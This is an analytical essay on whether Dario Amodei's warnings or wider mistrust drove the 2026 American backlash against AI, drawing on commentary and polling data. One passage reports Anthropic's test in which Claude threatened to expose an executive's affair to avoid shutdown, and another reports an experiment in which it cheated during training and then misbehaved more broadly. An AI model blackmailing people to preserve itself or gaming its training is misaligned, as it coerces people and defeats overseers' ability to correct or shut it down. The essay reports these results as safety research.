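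In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, an opinion piece published in TechRadar on August 26, Benedict Collins called Amodei's diagnosis "exactly right" but argued that people distrust AI because it has not earned their trust. He said AI leaders had sold the technology largely by telling executives that they could replace their workers. Collins recalled a private event at which a speaker predicted that superintelligence would eliminate up to half of the world's jobs within ten years, and the managers in the audience applauded. He did not name the speaker or the event, so readers have only his account of it.

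His examples of surveillance are easier to check. Flock sells cameras that read license plates to help police find suspects' cars, and officers have used them to stalk former partners and monitor colleagues. Some automated ticketing systems have fined the wrong drivers, who then had to prove their innocence. Agencies across the US military and law enforcement use Palantir's software.

Anthropic made none of these products, and reading license plates requires far less than a frontier model. Collins also gave the company credit for losing its Pentagon contract after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But most people probably don't distinguish AI products by who made them, and Anthropic did agree in 2024 to supply Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir.

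The Pentagon case also suggests why one company's good conduct may do little for the industry's reputation. OpenAI quickly took Anthropic's place, signing a new agreement that also prohibited spying on Americans. Someone who objects to all military AI would have seen one supplier replace another. If no single company can earn trust for AI as a whole, Amodei could argue for rules that bind every company when critics say he should simply behave better.

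A survey by CNBC and Generation Lab gives both Baker and Amodei reason to worry. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of young Americans did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% of those aged 18 to 34 distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg. Amodei's warnings had not won young people over, but Zuckerberg, who talks about AI much as Baker wants Amodei to, did only slightly better. The gap may partly reflect how many respondents had heard of each man.

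### Costs that arrive before the benefits

Casey Newton had made the economic argument about six weeks before the exchange, in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, so he was not replying to either man. He argued that AI's externalities (costs that fall on people who did not choose them) were growing faster than companies could address them. Newton discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, though the column is critical of the industry.

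Higher electricity bills affect people in particular places, but Newton noticed that other costs had started to reach everyone. AI data centers were taking most of the supply of memory and storage chips. Apple had raised MacBook and iPad prices by as much as 25%, and Microsoft planned to raise the price of an Xbox by $100 to $150. Manufacturers warned that prices would keep rising into 2027, and analysts thought the shortage could last through that year.

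Newton was more careful about jobs. He cited a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which had payroll data on 4.6 million workers. In that data, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year. For workers of all ages combined, exposed jobs had shrunk by only 0.2% over the year, while the least exposed grew by 0.1%. Unemployment was steady at 4.3%.

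The industry had responded with offers to cover electricity increases and with a $500 million program to test measures such as wage insurance. Newton thought the industry needed to pay much more of the cost, and soon. Neither Baker nor Amodei took up this practical demand in August. Families pay more for laptops whether Amodei sounds hopeful or gloomy, and a cancer drug in the 2030s would not offset that expense.

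Newton's account explains the growth of the backlash in 2026 better than its beginnings. Pew Research Center surveys had already recorded most of the rise in public concern by 2023, long before the memory shortage, so the early worry must have had other causes.

In *Think people hate AI now?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) expected the backlash against AI to get worse. Jasper Jackson, who wrote the lead item, observed that data centers have little material effect on most people, yet a majority hate them. He thought this anger would prove "merely a taster" because job losses would affect far more people, in the part of life they care about most.

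Jackson's best evidence was Anthropic's own estimate of its potential market. News reports that week had said the company planned to tell Wall Street that this market was worth more than $30 trillion, a figure based on all the paid work its models might do, most of which people do now. Jackson called such figures "pie-in-the-sky," and companies do calculate them to impress investors. But even 1% would be $300 billion of work a year, and some of that would come out of workers' wages. He found the industry's proposals for those workers vague, and cited Bill Gates's complaint that "there is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era."

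Other writers attributed the backlash to both fear and the industry's conduct. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, also written before the exchange, blamed fear, data centers, the power of tech billionaires, and products that get worse as companies extract more from their users. Amodei's warnings could plausibly have added to the fear, but it would be strange to hold them responsible for the other three.

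### Too weak, too grand or about the wrong thing

AI safety advocates also criticized Amodei, though not all of them wanted him to be more alarming. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reviewed Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI. He found it good in many respects, and it slightly raised his opinion of Anthropic, but he also saw major problems with it. He thought it suited readers who knew the basics but had not thought much about the risks. Harsher critics in the same movement accuse Anthropic's leaders of quietly weakening safety commitments and lobbying against strict laws. Some also blame Amodei for speeding up the AI race through his earlier work at OpenAI. They would say that his warnings matter less than his decision to keep building AI.

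On August 10, five days before Amodei's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and urged them to halt AI development. Sanders treated the industry's most worried executive and one of its most cheerful as part of the same problem. According to Mint Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026), when Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about a halt, none endorsed it and about half did not respond.

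Vlad Tenev, who runs the stock-trading company Robinhood, thought Amodei's January essay warned about the wrong catastrophe. He said the real harm was extreme economic power in the hands of Silicon Valley, as Hoffman (2026) reported in *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei has also written about concentrated wealth. Tenev also has a business interest in this argument, since Robinhood would gain customers if more small investors could buy into AI companies.

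Konwinski rejected both sides' remedies in July. He took the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objected that a handful of private companies were deciding, in the name of safety, who could work on the most advanced AI. He did not want openness at all costs either. He proposed a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies, where outsiders could study and build frontier models. This would give them some control that they don't get from a Claude subscription or a free download. But the commons would be extremely expensive, and somebody would still have to decide who could use it.

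AI ethics researchers have a more basic objection. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have long argued that predictions of AI doom and AI abundance both exaggerate what the technology can do and draw attention away from the harm it already causes. *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), the September 8 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, is about recent essays by Altman, Gates and Zuckerberg. Their argument would also apply to Amodei, who has written one long essay about AI's dangers and another about its benefits. But AI progress has weakened the claim that such predictions exaggerate the technology's abilities. By late 2026, concerns about surveillance and wages were easier to defend without the claim that AI systems are weak.

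### Were the posts meant for investors?

Several commentators suspected Amodei was really addressing people who would soon buy Anthropic's shares. The fullest version is *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* (2026), an August 17 newsletter issue of commentary and investment advice signed by "Harry and Anthony." It concludes of Amodei's case: "The argument reads like safety. It prices like equity." They took his statement that AI tends to concentrate power as a message to investors about where the money would end up. They thought the expected share price made sense only if Anthropic was going to be the last company standing, which is close to the remark Baker had relayed.

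Their own facts make this reading less convincing. Amodei had written that open-weight models shift power toward those with the most chips, and the newsletter stresses that Anthropic rents its chips. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic had also committed more than $130 billion to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. If Amodei had only wanted to raise the share price, he would have been unwise to remind investors how much power the companies renting chips to Anthropic had.

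Constantin, in a pointedly framed news report, noticed that Amodei's schedule for medical results put the listing "comfortably ahead of the glimmers." But the listing slipped from October to November 19 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), and Anthropic published its protein designs and its report on drug development before then. A suspicious reader could also question this timing, because Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) dates the filing of the prospectus to the same week as the drug report.

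Timing is weak evidence in any case. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a personal blog post, similarly accused Anthropic in June of raising money, filing to go public and then publishing a warning about its technology, "in that order." Anthropic was preparing its listing from at least June to November, so almost anything Amodei said in those months would have come shortly before the listing. Baker also chose the date of this argument.

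According to Shortform's (2026) summary of the August 21 episode of All-In, the hosts complained that Amodei had ignored the charge of regulatory capture for 18 months but answered quickly once an investor raised it. Baker, a hedge fund manager, is the kind of person who buys shares in a large listing. But he had also been polite and had accepted Amodei's good faith, which Sacks had not, and most people would rather answer a critic like that.

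Differences between what Anthropic tells investors and what it tells the public would be better evidence. The $30 trillion estimate is one sign of this, because the company would be presenting to investors as an opportunity much the same change that Amodei had publicly described as a danger to workers. Mowshowitz likewise wrote that the prospectus showed that the company's messages to investors differ from its other rhetoric. He called Anthropic "a frustrating company" that does many things in tension with each other. These differences support a charge of inconsistency, but they do not establish why Amodei wrote the posts.

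Much of what Amodei wrote in the posts would make a poor pitch to investors. He conceded that AI companies had not delivered on their promises and asked for rules that would slow his own company down. He also wrote about losing his father to hepatitis C a few years before a cure became available, which gives him a reason to care about medicine that has nothing to do with shares. American securities rules have also long limited what executives can say before a listing, so his lawyers might well have preferred that he say nothing. When Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy before the company's 2004 listing, it had to add the text to its prospectus. His own company's listing may have affected Amodei's tone or choice of examples, but there is little reason to think it explains his opinions, most of which he had published long before.

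*Inside the cult of Anthropic* (D'Ancona, 2026), an opinion article from the week after the listing, contrasts Anthropic's "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" with a trillion-dollar share sale and a breakneck pace of development that it says bring one closer. Amodei would have to answer this charge even if he were completely sincere.

### What Baker and Amodei could reply

Baker could accept most of the complaints about costs and still argue that warnings about AI contributed to the backlash. Newton wrote that fear for jobs was a primary anxiety behind the opposition to data centers, but also that there was no AI jobs crisis yet. Since the job losses have mostly not happened, the fear must come from something other than experience, and Amodei's prediction about entry-level office work was among the best-known warnings. But the fear could also come from employers who blame layoffs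 on AI, or from bosses who are visibly more excited about AI than their staff. Baker would need to show that the warnings added much to the fear from these other sources.

Baker could also point out that some of the anger rests on mistakes. Newton thought that complaints about water use were often overstated, and better communication can correct false beliefs, but it can't resolve complaints about electricity bills that really have gone up. If Baker wants the industry to have better advocates, he should probably also want it to pay more of the costs that Newton describes, since otherwise the advocates will have little to say in its defense. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, was closer to Baker's original advice and thought the word "safety" itself was hurting Amodei.

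Amodei could say that his critics have partly restated his own view. He never claimed that the public's distrust was irrational, and distrust that goes back decades presumably stems from decades of corporate conduct. He could add that he wants outsiders to check that conduct. He wrote in his first post that the right rules would "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies." In a new essay, covered by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, he listed what legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

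This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about dangerous models or unaccountable companies, but a much weaker one to people whose complaint is about money. The rules Amodei defended in August concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A company could pass every test in them while its data centers raised local electricity prices and its customers laid off junior staff.

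## What Amodei had said about AI's risks and benefits

On August 15, Amodei denied that his messaging had been "disproportionately negative" and described it as "about equally balanced between risks and benefits," according to PYMNTS. Fortune reports that he pointed to having written one major essay on the risks and one on the benefits. His claim is close to right about those two essays, but it is harder to defend for his writing as a whole, and harder still for what most Americans have probably heard him say.

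### The long essays

Amodei wrote about AI's benefits in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and about its risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He published a third long essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, two months before the argument with Baker.

| Essay | Approximate words | Share on benefits | Share on risks and responses to them |
|---|---|---|---|
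| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 14,500 | Nearly all | Little |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | 21,000 | Little | Nearly all |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* | 5,800 | 13% | 87% |

The word counts are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of characters on each web page, including notes, by 6.3. Fortune (2026) gave a similar length for the January essay, 20,000 words. Each section of an essay counts entirely toward its main subject, so the shares don't separate out hopeful remarks in the gloomy sections or worried remarks in the hopeful ones.

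If we count the first essay as entirely about benefits and the second as entirely about risks, benefits take up 41% of the two combined. Adding the June essay lowers this to 37%, so "about equally balanced" overstates the share given to benefits, but not absurdly.

The dates are more of a problem for Amodei, because almost everything he wrote at length about benefits is from 2024. In the two long essays he published in 2026 before the August exchange, benefits were the main subject of about 3% of the text. Two shorter essays from 2025, on limiting chip exports to China and on the need to understand how AI models work internally, were also mainly about avoiding dangers. Someone who started following him in 2026 would have had good reason to think he wrote about little besides AI's dangers.

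In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discussed physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work. He tried to estimate how much extra intelligence would speed up progress in each area, given that experiments take time, data can be scarce and laws limit what people may do. He was most optimistic about biology. A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, account for much of the field's progress, and he thought a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He was less hopeful about politics, where he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy.

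The same essay contains the best evidence against what he said in August. Near the beginning, he explained why he and Anthropic had not talked much about the benefits and would "probably continue, overall, to talk a lot about risks." He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. He also thought a company can sound like a propagandist when it talks about how wonderful its technology will be. He disliked it when AI leaders spoke like prophets leading people to salvation, and he thought talk of radical futures often sounded like science fiction, which made people take it less seriously.

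These are good reasons for talking more about risks than benefits. But Amodei told Baker that his messaging was balanced, when he could have said that he had emphasized risks on purpose and still thought that was right. He might have changed his approach after 2024, but the 2026 essays show little sign of it.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he wanted to "jolt people awake." He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser, he wrote, should worry that the new country might be hostile, that individuals might use its abilities to kill on a huge scale, or that a government or company might use it to seize power. Even if the country was peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or change the world too fast for society to cope. The essay's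 more frightening examples include an AI system that decides to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth.

Amodei hedged these claims, writing that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood," and that humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully. Mowshowitz thought he hedged too much, and objected that Amodei presented himself as the reasonable man between two extremes and dismissed people who spoke more plainly. A message that Baker finds too negative can therefore seem evasive to someone who thinks the danger is greater.

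The June essay is mostly about policy, and even its section on benefits is largely about how drug regulators might hold up new treatments. Amodei denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and rejected the idea that AI needed better marketing, as he would again in August. He wrote that people worried about AI because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real," and that public concern in response to openness about the risks was democratic accountability working as it should. In August, he instead blamed the public's worry on long-standing distrust. Both explanations could be true, but in June Amodei accepted that candid warnings produce concern and was satisfied with that result. That position is closer to Baker's account than the August post was.

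He also wrote in June that hostility to data centers was largely an outlet for "broader economic anxieties about AI." Amodei was one of the people who had done the most to publicize those anxieties.

### The forecast about entry-level jobs

In May 2025, Axios reported that Amodei had warned AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years." The wording was the reporters' paraphrase, but Amodei has since repeated the part about jobs in nearly the same words, including in a July 2025 interview transcribed by Singju Post.

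In the Axios interview, Amodei described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year, the government balances its budget, and a fifth of people have no job. The unemployment figure got most of the attention.

The forecast became broader as people retold it. Fortune (2025) left out "entry-level" and made it half of all white-collar jobs, and Ma did the same a year later. By the time Summify summarized the All-In episode of August 21, it had become 50% of jobs. In a company with 100 employees, 60 of them office workers and 10 of those at entry level, 5 jobs would be at risk under the original forecast, 30 under Fortune's version, and 50 under Summify's.

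Amodei can fairly complain about this, but what he said was still alarming. American unemployment was a little over 4% at the time, and he warned that it "could" rise to between two and five times that level. The word "could" is easy to miss next to such large numbers.

The forecast has until May 2030 to come true, but changes so far have been much too slow to meet it. If employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations kept shrinking at the 3.8% a year that Brynjolfsson's team found, it would fall by about 18% over five years. To fall by half, it would have to shrink by about 13% every year. The decline could accelerate, because AI models are improving quickly and employers may take a while to reorganize around them.

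### A softer line on work

Ma reported that Amodei has more recently talked of AI as a multiplier of output. This may be mostly a change of emphasis, though it sounds like a retraction.

If AI lets each worker produce twice as much, an employer can make the same amount with half the staff. Jobs survive only if customers buy about twice as much of the product once it gets cheaper. Economists call a strong version of this effect the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In a note to his June essay, Amodei wrote that AI might progress fast enough to overwhelm this effect. So he can call AI a multiplier and still expect many people to lose their jobs.

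In February, Amodei discussed the future of software engineering with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don’t Know if the Models Are Conscious’* lists "centaur" chess among the topics. The term refers to the period after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, when a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Amodei thought software engineering had reached a similar stage. Demand for engineers might even rise during it, he thought, but it could be very short.

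His other statements from 2026 also describe both benefits and risks. In January, according to Fortune, he said AI companies should steer business customers toward uses that bring in new revenue rather than ones that only save on labor. In April, he again warned of a "serious employment crisis." In June, he wrote that AI would create new economic opportunities, and he repeated his prediction that one person would be able to build a billion-dollar company. But he also saw "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts. Unlike his 2025 forecast, this warning included no percentage or deadline.

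### Interviews, clips and headlines

Ma reports that Amodei blames his gloomy reputation on social media clips, which he says often exaggerate the pessimism in his statements to get clicks. The full-length versions tend to include both risks and benefits. In the July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that he and Anthropic had often explained AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists. He said he felt obliged to warn about the risks because the world could be so good if everyone got things right. He was also angry that people called him a "doomer". That October, Amodei (2025) put human progress first in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* and agreed with Vice President JD Vance on the importance of breakthroughs in medicine.

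According to Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, a transcript of the interview, Douthat told listeners that the conversation would be about the perils of AI but that he wanted to start with the promise. Before that, the audience heard a short excerpt in which Amodei called the situation "such a crisis" that people should devote almost all of their effort to getting through it. The Times took the interview's title from his remark that nobody knows whether AI models are conscious, and the title didn't mention the benefits he described or most of the risks.

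There is good evidence that negative wording attracts readers. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analyzed about 105,000 headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its visitors, often several for the same story. They found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3%. The effect is small, and the stories were not mainly about AI. But editors and recommendation systems choose among thousands of headlines and clips, so a small preference can greatly influence what people see.

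News coverage of Amodei mostly fits his complaint. Axios's article on the January essay noted that he was optimistic about humanity's chances, but its headline was "Anthropic's warning to the world." Semafor summarized his messaging in August as the idea that AI could centralize power and cause mass job displacement, though it also reported his remark about actually curing cancer. Ma's headline quoted "some new way to screw them over" from a post in which Amodei was defending himself against the charge of being too negative. PYMNTS, however, led with his denial that he was a pessimist.

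In September, a low-level Anthropic employee who had worked there for four months warned that AI could end humanity, and the warning got 142 million views on X, Axios reported. A saved copy of Amodei's first August post shows seven million. The difference suggests that Amodei has only limited control over what the public hears from his company. It doesn't measure the appeal of bad news, because the posts differed in too many other ways, and most people have little interest in revenue thresholds.

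### The All-In rebuttal

On August 21, the All-In hosts disputed that clips were to blame. They argued that Anthropic itself had sought the alarming headlines, citing the job forecast and the company's studies of its own models.

According to Shortform, Sacks thought Anthropic had planned the forecast for maximum media impact, and he noted that former President Obama had shared it. He also said it was looking unsubstantiated as time passed. Shortform's summary dates the forecast to 2023, which is too early and would leave it much less time to come true than it has.

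Amodei would presumably agree that he wanted people to hear the warning. He wrote in June that he had talked about job losses in interviews and essays so that policymakers and businesses could prepare. Whether this was a public service or a campaign for regulation depends on his motives and on whether the forecast is reasonable. Either way, he can't attribute the forecast's fame to people who edit videos, because he gave a news outlet a large number and a short time frame, and the outlet published them.

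The second example was what Sacks called Anthropic's "blackmail study." Researchers at the company gave Claude access to the email of a fictional business. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and Claude sometimes threatened to expose him. Sacks objected that Anthropic had used more than 200 prompts designed to produce an alarming result, then promoted it on the CBS program 60 Minutes. He also cited criticism from the UK government's AI safety institute that the test put the model under extreme pressure.

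The scenario was contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged when it published the study that it had deliberately left the model few good options. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Amodei had already answered the objection that such tests are contrived in January, when he argued that real training might contain similar traps that developers recognize only afterward. He also cited an experiment using Anthropic's real training environments, in which Claude cheated and then started to misbehave in other ways. This is a good defense of doing the research but a weaker defense of publicizing it, because many television viewers will remember the blackmail and forget the conditions.

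In the same essay, Amodei came close to conceding the point about publicity. He wrote that Anthropic had "broadcasted model behaviors more loudly" when they were especially concerning, giving blackmail as an example. He wanted other developers and researchers to know what to look for. That makes sense for a safety researcher, but it means Anthropic does some of the same selecting that Amodei complains about on social media.

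Even so, two alarming examples can't refute a claim about balance, because the hosts would also have to count the hopeful messages. In the 60 Minutes broadcast, for example, Amodei also predicted much faster medical progress. The hosts preferred Zuckerberg and Huang as spokesmen for the industry and, according to Summify, gave Altman credit for admitting that he had been too negative about jobs.

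### What he says and what people hear

Amodei defended what he had written and said as balanced, while Baker worried about how it affected the public. Amodei could still come across to most people as a pessimist even if he were even-handed in every interview.

Suppose Amodei spends 30 minutes of an interview on risks and 30 on benefits. If people share clips about risks four times as often, someone who sees only the clips will hear about risks 80% of the time. For that person to hear equally about both, he would have to spend 48 minutes on benefits and 12 on risks. Anyone who listened to the whole interview, perhaps including the legislators he most wants to reach, would then hear a much more optimistic view than he holds.

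Amodei could take the problem seriously without going that far. He knows how people will use his words, and he could tie the hopeful and frightening parts of a forecast together so closely that it is hard to quote one without the other. He tried something like this in May 2025, when he mentioned a cure for cancer and 20% of people without jobs in the same sentence, but it did not work very well.

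Researchers could measure how much of the gloom comes from Amodei and how much from the selection of excerpts. They could mark each passage in a sample of his interviews as about risks, benefits or neither, then do the same for the resulting headlines and clips, weighted by views. Amodei's explanation would be right if the interviews were roughly even and the clips were mostly about risks, while the hosts would have the better case if the interviews themselves were mostly about risks. Including Zuckerberg and Huang would also be useful, because if clips made them sound gloomy too, there would be little point in asking Amodei to talk more like them.

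## Whether warnings or mistrust turned Americans against AI

Baker and Amodei explained the same change in public opinion differently, and we can compare both explanations with the polls. If Baker is right that warnings like Amodei's drove the change, opinion should have worsened soon after the warnings spread, mostly among people who heard them. Those people should also give reasons that resemble the warnings, such as lost office jobs, engineered viruses or loss of control over AI. If Amodei is right that mistrust drove the change, people who distrust companies and government should be more hostile to AI, whether or not they have heard any warnings. Their reasons should mostly be about who controls AI and how they will use it.

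Some evidence fits both explanations. Someone might fear for her job because she read Amodei's forecast, or because she thinks her employer would use any new tool to cut staff. Timing distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. Most of the national rise in concern came in 2023, before Amodei's best-known warnings, but fear about jobs grew after them.

### When opinion changed

The longest series comes from the polling organization Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, the question also described AI as computer programs designed to learn human tasks, so that year's figure is slightly less comparable. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. The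 figures by age group come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Survey dates | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

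Nearly all of the national increase in concern about AI came between December 2022 and August 2023. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level office jobs in late May 2025 and published his long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. Pew began its 2025 survey less than two weeks after the forecast and found no increase in concern. A year later, after the essay and much more publicity, concern had risen by only two points.

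This weakens Baker's claim if it is about Amodei in particular, but less so if it is about warnings in general. In March 2023, Musk and many researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But in those same months, tens of millions of people first tried ChatGPT, teachers began to worry about cheating, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Pew did not repeat its question between these events, so we can't separate their effects.

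Age groups have also moved in opposite directions while the national figure has stayed flat since 2023. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points from 2024 to 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points from 2023 to 2026. Polls measure single age groups less precisely than the whole public, but these changes are large. Neither explanation predicts the drop among the older group, who had heard more warnings by 2026 than in 2023 and had no obvious new reason to trust the industry.

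The trend among young adults supports Baker's argument more, since Amodei's forecast was about the jobs they were applying for. But half of the 16-point rise had already happened by mid-June 2025, less than three weeks after the forecast.

Quinnipiac University (2026) published polls in April 2025 and March 2026, before and after most of the publicity about the forecast. Interviewers for the second poll surveyed 1,397 adults by phone from March 19 to 23, and its margin of error was 3.3 points.

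| Share of adults who thought that… | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
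| They can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever | 75% | 76% |

Expectations about jobs changed the most, as Baker would predict. But, as Amodei would predict, the share who felt that AI's leaders do not represent them grew almost as much as the share who expected AI to harm their daily lives. Both increases probably came partly from people who previously had no opinion. On daily life, the share with no opinion fell by 7 points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4.

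Trust in AI's answers hardly changed. But that question is mainly about accuracy, and a person can find a chatbot fairly reliable without trusting the company that runs it.

If Amodei's forecast made people fear for their jobs, the effect seems to have been delayed. YouGov (2025) found that the share who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell between March and June 2025. Concern that AI might end the human race rose from 37% to 43% over the same months, although Amodei's most famous warning that spring was about work. YouGov had found 46% with that concern in April 2023, shortly after the open letter about a pause. This fear seems to rise and fall, perhaps with the news, rather than growing steadily as more people issue warnings.

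Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good also fell before rising, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, with 11 points of that rise in the last year. Overall opinion improved for two years while AI leaders kept giving warnings, which is hard to explain if warnings were the main influence.

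Gallup also asked whether people trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with at least some trust rose 10 points from 2023 to 2025, to 31% (Gallup (2025)), and then slipped to 27%. Trust rose as opinion of AI improved and fell as it worsened, which gives Amodei's position some support. But by 2026, about as many people thought AI harmful as in 2023, even though trust was still about 6 points higher, so something else had probably made opinion worse.

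Other pollsters found that feelings had grown stronger. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% of respondents did not trust AI at all in May 2026, up 9 points from the previous August. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. Pew's question would miss this kind of change because a mildly worried person and a furious one both count as more concerned than excited.

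Unlike the other polls, a series by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, found rising optimism about AI. In April 2026, 70% of the public expected AI to be good for society on balance within five years, up from 58% the previous fall (Just Capital, 2026). Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap between this and the other polls, but they can't easily explain the rise. People may be getting more annoyed with AI as it is now and more hopeful about what it could become.

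### Who is hostile

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked how much they had heard about AI, the closest any of these polls comes to measuring exposure to warnings. People who had not used AI in the past month had heard the least, yet 54% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. Only 29% of heavy users, who had heard far more, expected this.

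People who dislike AI presumably avoid it, so their opinion may explain their lack of use, which weakens this apparent evidence against Baker. Adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI and were still fairly negative. Quinnipiac found the opposite pattern, with half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. None of these questions covered whether people had heard warnings from AI executives, so someone who had "heard a great deal" about AI might have heard mostly about other topics, such as homework.

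Differences by party are more revealing. According to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%. By March 2026, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The parties' views of OpenAI also diverged. In the Axios Harris Poll, its reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026).

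Mistrust explains the partisan difference over AI better than warnings do. Trump returned to office in January 2025 with several tech billionaires at his inauguration, and his administration promoted AI. This gave Democrats who distrusted him a new reason to distrust the industry, whereas a forecast about office jobs should not frighten Democrats more than Republicans. Baker could answer that Republicans were reassured when Trump and his advisers dismissed the warnings, while Democrats had no such reassurance. But that explanation also depends on trust, because the dismissals would reassure only people who believed Trump and his advisers.

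Young Americans distrust more than AI. Fortune (2025) summarized a Harvard poll of 2,040 people aged 18 to 29, who were anxious about money and doubted that political leaders or systems were working for them. When Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) asked people aged 18 to 34 which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, more than chose either party. Fortune (2026) argued that universities and employers had let this generation down before AI did. This argument is plausible and closely fits Amodei's account. But Pew's oldest respondents were slightly more concerned about AI than its youngest, at 59% against 55%, so young people's alienation can't fully explain the backlash.

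### The reasons people give

Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, some in the winter and some in the summer of 2026. People were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's online safety was next at 61% negative, followed by jobs at 58%. The list did not include biological weapons or loss of control, so we can't tell how those would have ranked.

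Amodei's warnings could have contributed partly to Americans' fears about jobs, but their fears about privacy and children probably came from some 15 years of reading about what social media companies do with their data and their teenagers. In Anthropic's late-2025 survey, described in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, dependence on AI for thinking was a leading worry alongside jobs. Brookings cites a poll in which 61% of young adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 58% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, opinions that people can form by watching their classmates use a chatbot.

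Medical research was the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas in which more people expected good than harm (57% to 16%). Amodei may find this encouraging, because it suggests that people haven't dismissed the promise of AI medicine, even if they are tired of hearing about it. But in early 2026 people already expected medical progress and were still pessimistic about AI's overall effect.

Few people vote based on the risk of extinction from AI, even if they expect it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from May 29 to June 3. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Someone who really expected extinction would presumably care about it more than gas prices, so many of these answers may express general unease about AI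 rather than a settled belief.

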